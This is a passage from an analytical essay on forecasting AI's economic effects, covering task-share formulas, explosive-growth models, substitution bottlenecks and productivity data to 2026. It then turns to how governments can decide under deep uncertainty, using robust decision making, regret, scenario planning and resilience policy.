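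A larger estimate comes from misapplying the formula. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time for a task by 8 percent. It projects an average productivity gain of 175 percent and multiplies this by 19.9 percent of tasks and a labour share of 57 percent, which gives about 20 percent over ten years. But the formula uses cost savings, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Someone who gets 175 percent more done needs 64 percent less time for each task. Using 64 percent gives about 7 percent, before any allowance for tasks that are not worth automating. Hulten's result is also only approximate for changes this large.

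### Goods that nobody buys yet

The formula weights each task by what people spend on it now. A good that nobody can buy yet has a weight of zero, however much people will want it later. Suppose households in 1800 spent 2 percent of their income on candles and lamp oil. If light had become free, the formula would have put the gain at 2 percent, because it could not have included later goods such as cinema and television.

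Patel asked Besiroglu who would consume the output of an economy a hundred times larger. Besiroglu said people would buy more of what they have today, since average world income is only about $10,000 a year and some people happily spend millions. But he thought new kinds of goods mattered more. He said the Industrial Revolution increased consumption mainly through greater variety in transport, medicine, entertainment and food. If AI does the same, Acemoglu's formula is missing a variable for new goods, and better estimates of its four inputs will not correct the omission.

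The formula also leaves out faster research and any new tasks that people may do once AI has taken over old ones. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate covers only the production of goods and services. They expect AI to help scientists find new ideas, which would raise growth permanently, whereas cheaper production raises it only until every firm has adopted AI. They don't estimate the size of this effect, partly because people still have to test the results, as chemists must when an AI system proposes millions of new materials.

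In a second estimate, Aghion and Bunel compared AI with earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in the 1920s, as factories adopted electricity. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer boom of 1996 to 2007. A similar wave from AI would therefore add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Electricity and computers brought many new goods, so this method allows for new goods from AI without naming them, at least to the extent that statisticians counted the earlier ones. But it relies on two waves chosen because they were large. The timing is also uncertain. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories had to install separate motors for their machines in place of the central shaft that had driven them all.

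Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, objected to the list of tasks itself. He thought Acemoglu's figure was reasonable for improved versions of existing language models, which he called "LLMs, but better", but he expected most of the gains to come from tasks that AI could not yet do. Economists had drawn the list too narrowly before. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for it. Later in the decade others described AI as a machine for making predictions. A 2016 list of what AI could and could not do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

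Erdil is right about those lists, and his case is stronger now that AI writes most of the leading AI companies' code. But a new ability raises output only when firms use it and the rest of their work can keep up.

### When output buys more workers

Other economists start by assuming that AI can do nearly any job. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, explain why growth might then speed up. Today a country can invest in more machines, but it can't expand its workforce the same way. If AI can replace workers, a firm that wants more labour can buy more chips. Part of what the new AI workers produce pays for more chips, so the workforce grows with investment instead of with births. Some of the AI workers also do research, which makes all the others more productive.

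In their model, output is

*Y* = *AK*^*β*,

where *K* is all the capital, including AI, and *A* is the level of technology. If investment in research doubles for good, *A* eventually rises by a factor of 2^*r*. Growth accelerates when *β* + *r* is greater than 1. They take *r* to be 0.32, from a study of American productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

When people do the work, labour's exponent is about 0.7, which leaves about 0.3 for *β*, the exponent on machines. Adding *r*, the exponent on research, of 0.32 gives 0.62, so doubling both machines and research multiplies output by 2^0.62, or about 1.5. Each round of investment adds proportionally less, and growth fades unless the population grows too. If AI can do all the work, *β* rises to 1 and the sum to 1.32. Doubling both machines and research then multiplies output by about 2.5, which allows a larger round of investment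 next time.

This produces the same kind of curve as von Foerster's population equation. The feedback behind that curve stopped working around 1900, when richer families began having fewer children. Tom Davidson, who later built the model of AI speeding up its own development, argued in a 2021 report that AI could restore it. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson gave explosive growth this century a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, which is fast enough to double it about every 2.6 years.

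The number of chips does not depend on birth rates, but investors can buy fewer chips, and governments can limit how people use them. A model fitted to the centuries before 1900 could therefore fail again if a relation it assumes changes.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30 percent without any new ideas, if AI workers are cheap enough. If an AI worker as productive as an average American costs *c* dollars to build, the economy has to save and invest at least this share of its output:

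(*c* / 150,000)^0.7.

They assume that such a worker needs as much computation as a human brain, which puts *c* at $15,000 and the required saving rate at 20 percent. Western countries have often saved that much. If *c* were $3,000, the rate would be 6 percent, but at $150,000 the economy would have to invest everything it produced. In 2025 Besiroglu gave Patel a simpler version. A chip with about the brain's computing power cost $30,000 and could earn a human salary of $50,000 to $100,000, so it would pay for itself within a year. Only the first such chips would earn that much, because wages would fall as their number grew, as Hanson argued about emulated workers. Both calculations also assume software as efficient as the brain, and nobody has written such software.

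*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, links these steps to the variables in Cotra's forecast. Investment buys chips and research, which together increase effective compute. The amount used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the amount used for running AI determines how many "digital workers" do them. Their work raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change the model's settings on a website, including how much computation full automation needs, how quickly firms can build new capacity, and how well AI substitutes for people. They can also choose whether displaced workers find other jobs or never work again, and whether investors are unsure that AI will succeed. That uncertainty may reduce investment and slow automation.

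GATE includes more than Acemoglu's formula does, but has the same main omission. It allows for no new tasks and no technical progress outside AI. It also doesn't treat data as a separate limit on what AI can learn, and its mapping from computation to tasks inherits the uncertainty in Cotra's anchors.

### How tight are the bottlenecks?

*AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to meet clients and wait for court dates. If drafting takes 30 percent of the lawyer's time, the whole job takes 15 percent less time, and even instant drafting would save only 30 percent.

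How much such tasks hold back an economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about *σ* percent more of it relative to the other. When *σ* is 0, they need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Suppose AI does a share *a* of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. If all tasks start out equally important and *σ* is below 1, output can rise to at most

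(1 / (1 − *a*))^(1/(1 − *σ*))

times its old level. The table gives this limit.

| Share of tasks AI does | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

There is no such limit if *σ* is 1 or more, or if AI does every task. A forecaster who is sure that AI will do half of all work but unsure whether *σ* is 0.5 or 0.8 cannot tell whether output could rise fourfold or thirty-twofold.

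The growth rate also depends on how fast automation happens. A fourfold rise means growth of 7 percent a year if it takes twenty years and 32 percent a year if it takes five. Erdil and Besiroglu use this as a third argument for explosive growth, though such growth might last only a few years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads fast enough.

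Sceptical economists often reply with Baumol's cost disease. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever machines cannot improve, and slow progress there lowers average growth. Aghion and two colleagues showed in 2018 that an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow slowly for this reason. In research, too, a few steps that AI cannot speed up may hold back all the others.

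Erdil and Besiroglu accept the effect, but they told Patel that critics have to specify which tasks will hold growth back, what share of the economy those tasks make up, and what *σ* is. Erdil added that even in the worst case, people would move from automated jobs to the remaining ones and raise output there. The first column of the table includes this gain.

Their demand for numbers is fair, but it applies equally to them. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in general put *σ* below 1, but they come from machines that could do only part of a worker's job. Nobody has measured *σ* for AI that can do most of it. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their conclusion applies economic models to untested conditions. In 2023 they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and named shortages of land and energy among the possible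 obstacles. They consider regulation the strongest objection. Erdil told Patel it would be reasonable to put the chance of worldwide rules strict enough to prevent explosive growth at 10 or 20 percent.

### The same evidence, read differently

The disagreement may be less about AI than it seems. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) compares the writings of "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with those of sceptics. It concludes that the two camps differ mainly over how to read history, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether progress tends to accelerate or level off. For example, Acemoglu limited his forecast to ten years and doubted that anyone could forecast AI's effect on research beyond that, while Davidson considered the whole century.

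An early example is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extended the doubling of coal output into a general law of accelerating progress. He later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The physicist Theodore Modis, a sceptic, prefers S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then flatten. In 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 percent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines and people to merge in the 2040s, replied to Modis that they disagreed only about how long the curves would take to flatten.

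Bloom's research further supports Fisher and Severini's thesis. It found that each researcher's contribution to growth halves about every 13 years, which they cite as a problem for transformationalists. Erdil and Besiroglu base their value of 0.32 on the same research but still get accelerating growth, because they assume that the number of AI researchers can increase faster than ideas become harder to find.

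But Fisher and Severini based their conclusion on essays and books rather than a survey of forecasters, and it fits the economists less well. Erdil and Acemoglu disagree about which tasks AI will be able to do within the same ten years, a question about the technology that is quickly being answered.

### Productivity up to 2026

Output per hour at American nonfarm businesses grew by an average of 1.05 percent a year from 2010 to 2019, and by 2.20 percent a year from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to early 2026. If AI had caused the whole 1.15-point difference, Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points would be far too low, and Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 would also be too low.

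AI probably did not cause all of the faster growth in output per hour. The faster growth began before most firms had used AI for anything, and it only matches the rate of the earlier computer boom. The pandemic also disrupted employment just before the later period. And output per hour rises when firms buy more equipment, an effect that total factor productivity excludes.

The later average also contains only about three and a half separate years of data. It covers 14 quarterly figures, but each compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so successive figures overlap. Allowing for this, the difference between the two averages is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

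Newer forecasts made with the same formula are higher. *AI Economics* reports that calculations based on how people use Anthropic's models give between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.06 for the final version of Acemoglu's estimate. Data on real use are a better basis than guesses about which tasks AI might affect, but the newer figures may be too high because people choose to use AI where it helps most and Anthropic has an interest in a high number.

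The evidence up to 2026 therefore favours the share-and-saving formula with inputs closer to Aghion and Bunel's than to Acemoglu's. The explosive models predict growth of 30 percent a year only once AI can replace people in most work, so the fact that no large economy has come near that rate barely counts against them. Until AI can do that, both kinds of model allow growth to rise by about a percentage point, just as the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* look alike before their turning points. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models almost twice as fast as before, which fits the idea that AI speeds up research. But AI research is a tiny part of the economy, and much of the rest needs laboratories, factories and trials.

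Economists could learn more about *σ* by tracking spending on tasks that AI has taken over. If *σ* is 0.5 and the price of those tasks falls a hundredfold relative to everything else, spending on them should fall tenfold relative to the rest. If *σ* is above 1, relative spending on them should rise. The steep rise in total AI spending as prices have fallen is weak evidence of a high *σ*, because much of that money comes from new users and new tasks. A proper test would track spending on a fixed group of tasks, such as translation or customer service, for several years after AI had taken them over.

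## How should people decide if the forecasts cannot be relied on?

Economists would need several years to measure how far AI replaces other work, but governments must write budgets and approve power stations in the meantime. Researchers have proposed ways to make such decisions without a single best forecast. The most developed is to look for a policy that does tolerably well in many possible futures.

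### Trying a policy in many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this robust decision making. They developed it at RAND, an American research organisation, for what they call deep uncertainty. This is close to radical uncertainty, but it also covers cases where people disagree about which outcomes are good. The method has four steps:

1. The people involved list the policies they could adopt, the uncertain factors outside their control, the ways these might interact, and the measures of success.
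2. A computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Analysts look for the futures in which a policy fails and work out what those futures have in common.
4. They revise the policy to deal with the failures and test it again.

They judge a policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future. If *V*(*j*, *f*) is the result of policy *j* in future *f*, its regret is

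max *V*(*k*, *f*) − *V*(*j*, *f*),

where the maximum is taken over every policy *k* on the list.

Suppose a government can build a large power station now or wait five years. The table gives made-up net benefits in billions of pounds.

| Electricity demand | Build now | Wait | Regret of building | Regret of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Grows slowly | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
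| Doubles | 12 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Waiting is better in two of the three futures, but it could leave the government £10 billion worse off than the best choice, while building would leave it at most £4 billion worse off. A cautious government would therefore build. If flat and slowly growing demand are equally likely, building also has the lower average regret whenever the chance that demand doubles is above 20 percent.

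The government can then look for a better policy. If it buys the site and gets planning permission now, but builds only if demand rises, the results might be −1, 3 and 9, and the largest regret would be only 3.

Regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose the government could also close an old power station, which would gain £8 billion if demand stays flat and lose £10 billion otherwise. The largest regret of building rises to £12 billion and that of waiting stays at £10 billion, so a government using this rule should now wait rather than build, even though it would never choose to close the old station, which has the largest regret of all. L. J. Savage, who proposed the rule of minimising the largest regret, had already described several problems with it. Lempert and colleagues therefore use regret mainly to find a policy's weaknesses, and leave the final choice to the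 people responsible.

### From pollution to water supply

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* demonstrates its method on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century, using a simple model called Wonderland. No fixed rate of cutting industrial pollution did well in every future. A target of stopping pollution from growing did better, but a computer search found a future in which cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and meeting the target wrecked those countries' economies.

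The revised policy kept the target but relaxed it if the cost went above 1 percent of national income. It failed in 51 of 2,278 futures. A stricter policy did better on average in those 51, but Lempert and colleagues calculated that the stricter policy would be the better choice overall only if each of the 51 were nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. Their combined probability would then be about 19 percent, compared with 2 percent if all the futures were equally likely. People who can't agree on a full set of probabilities may agree on whether this combined probability is above or below 19 percent. However, the computer drew its futures evenly from ranges that the analysts had chosen, and other ranges would have given a different number of failures.

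This method needs a list of variables too. Wonderland did not include education, so nobody could use it to test whether better schools would help. Lempert and colleagues accept that no one can know every factor that will matter. They asked a panel of colleagues to suggest surprises, and the panel suggested a leap in clean technology, a global epidemic, and later generations who live in virtual worlds and care nothing for nature. None of these made the policy perform much worse, but Lempert and colleagues thought the panel could have found one that did with more time.

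Leaving an invention out of such an analysis does little harm if the invention acts through a variable that is included. For example, a new clean fuel would reduce pollution per unit of output, which is already a variable. But an invention that creates a new kind of danger would not be in any of the 2,278 futures. The method therefore protects people well against wrong values for its variables, somewhat against changed relations between them if people run several models, and very little against missing variables.

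RAND has since used this approach for real decisions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a Californian water agency whose 25-year plan had ignored climate change. In nearly 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than expected. Costs were high when less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change also had a larger effect on imported water. When the analysts simulated the agency checking supply against demand every five years and adjusting the plan, the number of expensive futures fell to about 30. These are model results, so they do not show that the agency's real costs fell.

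RAND's other example is a 2007 debate over whether federal terrorism insurance would save American taxpayers money. Two government agencies had concluded that it would cost them money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND tried every level of payment from 0 to 100 percent and found that the insurance saved money at almost every level above zero. The agencies had included the right variable, but their conclusion depended on an unlikely value for it.

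### Five stories about AI

Scenario planners describe a few futures in detail instead of simulating thousands. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or many compete.

Policymakers can ask what a proposed law would do in each story. In "Plateau", for instance, progress slows and many people run AI models that companies have published openly. In one ending, these models bring cheap, useful services to almost everyone. In the other, a large training run succeeds, a rival company publishes a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards and attack businesses and local governments. A ban on publishing such models would do harm in the first ending and good in the second, so policymakers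 might look for a measure that helps in both, such as better computer security.

The two variables leave out whether AI systems do what their developers intend, how quickly firms adopt them, and how the public reacts. CFG began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, whose answers can combine in 512 ways. It then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. The factors it left out include a public backlash, a global economic crisis, the loss of Taiwan's chip factories and mass unemployment. CFG reasoned that these either act through the nine it kept or follow from them. Some still appear in the stories, one of which includes an invasion of Taiwan.

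CFG also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible but less useful to policymakers. That is a reasonable way to choose exercises, but it means the share of stories that end badly doesn't measure how likely a bad outcome is.

CFG deliberately gave no likelihoods, yet its summary calls futures without disruption "unlikely", which is a forecast. Readers also need likelihoods as events make some of the five stories less plausible. In one story, "Plateau", progress has levelled off by late 2026, but in reality AI systems were solving famous problems in mathematics by then. A plateau could still come later, but a government that kept giving all five stories equal attention would be ignoring evidence.

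### Keeping options open

Erdil told Patel that being able to adapt matters more than having a detailed plan for AI, because people will learn so much along the way that today's plans will be obsolete. Erdil would prefer better institutions in general.

The British bombing estimates support this. In 1937 planners expected about 600,000 deaths in 60 days, ten times as many civilians as air attacks killed in Britain during the whole war. They prepared for mass death and made too little provision for people who survived but lost their homes. By mid-1941 about one Londoner in six had been made homeless.

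But the example also shows that a forecast can be useful even when it is far too high. This one was right that bombers would come, and that was enough reason for the government to organise fire crews, shelters and hospital beds before the war. These were badly needed in 1940, and a government that had waited to see how bad the bombing was would have had far fewer of them.

Erdil admitted that he did not know how to build a general ability to adapt. He and Besiroglu also made large forecasts themselves. Their company aims to speed up the automation of work, and Erdil defended this to Patel by estimating that each year of delay might lead to 100 million deaths. At $10 million a life, that comes to $1,000 trillion. This is a forecast from two key variables, and the number of deaths looks too high, since only about 60 million people a year now die from all causes.

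### What could someone in the 1500s have done for us?

Borrowing a question from Hanson, Besiroglu argues that people can do little about the distant future. Someone in the 1500s, knowing only what people knew then, would have struggled to find anything that would predictably help us. Besiroglu thinks we are in a worse position, because far more change lies between us and the point where technology stops advancing than between the 1500s and today. He and Erdil both recommend concentrating on the near future because they think we can't tell what will help later people, not because they think those people matter less.

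Patel offered the British campaigners against slavery as a counterexample from the 1700s. Erdil replied that industry had made slavery inefficient, and that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel pointed out that the Roman economy was highly developed and still relied on slaves. They didn't settle the disagreement, and it would be hard to settle because nobody can rerun history without the campaigners. Erdil accepted that individual actions can have lasting effects on things like language and religion.

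The evidence from the 1500s is mixed. Many people had left money to English monasteries so that monks would pray for them for ever, but Henry VIII closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1541. Others founded schools and colleges, some of which still teach, although their founders would find hardly anything familiar in the lessons. These lasted partly because later generations could change them. That fits Erdil's advice, but it is based only on the schools that survived, and plenty of others closed.

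### Resilience as policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, but accept that they may be wrong. They therefore want governments to prepare for harms that nobody has predicted, for example by collecting reports of AI accidents, protecting whistleblowers, strengthening computer security and hiring technical experts.

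"AI as Normal Technology" argues against trying to restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies never failing. It also questions whether developers can make AI safe through changes to the model alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish an advertiser from someone trying to steal a password, but the recipient's email provider can check the email for signs of fraud.

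Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from, such as email fraud. A pathogen that killed a large part of the population might not be such a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that slow adoption will usually leave time to respond is itself a forecast about the rate of adoption. If it is wrong, many of their measures would still help but might not be enough.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) try to combine preparation with forecasting in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that AI models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction. They advise governments to take seriously the shift in forecasts towards earlier dates for advanced AI, without waiting for experts to agree, and to favour measures that are useful whenever it arrives, such as the expertise to test AI systems.

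They also recommend different timing for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Research funding should continue steadily regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, if governments have already built the means to deliver it.

Preparing too much also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that hasty rules could favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. If a catastrophe is bad enough, the possibility of it can seem to justify almost any precaution. They recommend choosing measures that help in many futures, but a measure can help a little in every future and still be far too weak for the worst one.

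### Uncertainty is not safety

Some people conclude from this uncertainty that little needs to be done. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes this as arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He accuses Tyler Cowen of reasoning this way about AI, and responds that if people really have no idea when something will happen, it may happen soon.

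Doubting a forecast can make early dates more likely as well as late ones. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 expected human-level AI in 2050, with errors that follow a bell curve and a standard deviation of 10 years. That implies about a 2 percent chance of arrival before 2030 and the same chance of arrival after 2070. A critic who thinks the forecast is much less reliable might double the standard deviation to 20 years. If dates before 2020 are excluded, the chance of arrival before 2030 then rises to about 10 percent, and the chance of arrival after 2070 rises to about 17 percent.

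Forecasters have also erred in both directions. The bombing planners expected far worse than what happened, while most recent forecasters have underestimated AI. So someone who dismisses the forecasts and plans as if the next twenty years will resemble the last twenty is making a forecast too, and has to defend it like any other.

Cowen's defenders can argue that most new technologies have done more good than harm, even though nobody foresaw their effects. This is a real argument, but it predicts the future from the past, so it no longer rests on knowing nothing. It also depends on AI being similar enough to earlier technologies. Alexander's argument doesn't show that disaster is likely either, since ignorance about the future is no better a reason to expect disaster than to expect safety.

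### Decisions that cannot wait

Flexible policies work only if people have time to change course after a warning. A country may need a decade to plan and build a large power station. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance and retraining also take years of legislation and administration, so governments cannot wait until people lose their jobs to start. If a measure takes *L* years to put in place and the warning comes only *W* years before people need it, a government that waits for the warning will be *L* − *W* years late.

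One warning sign that Sarma and colleagues suggest is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Suppose a government starts drafting a law when AI can do two-week projects, and needs the law in force by the time AI can do year-long ones. At 2,000 working hours a year, a year-long project is 25 times as long as a two-week one. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, about the current pace by some estimates, AI will be able to do year-long projects after 4 × log₂ 25, or about 19 months. A law that takes three years would be about 17 months late. To be on time, the government would have to start before the warning sign appeared, relying on a forecast.

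That forecast does not have to be precise. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion on a measure that would save £20 billion if human-level AI arrives by 2030, but nothing otherwise. The measure is worth paying for if the chance of that arrival is above 5 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of something similar at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent. The government would have to decide which group to believe, and doing nothing would mean acting on the superforecasters' figure.
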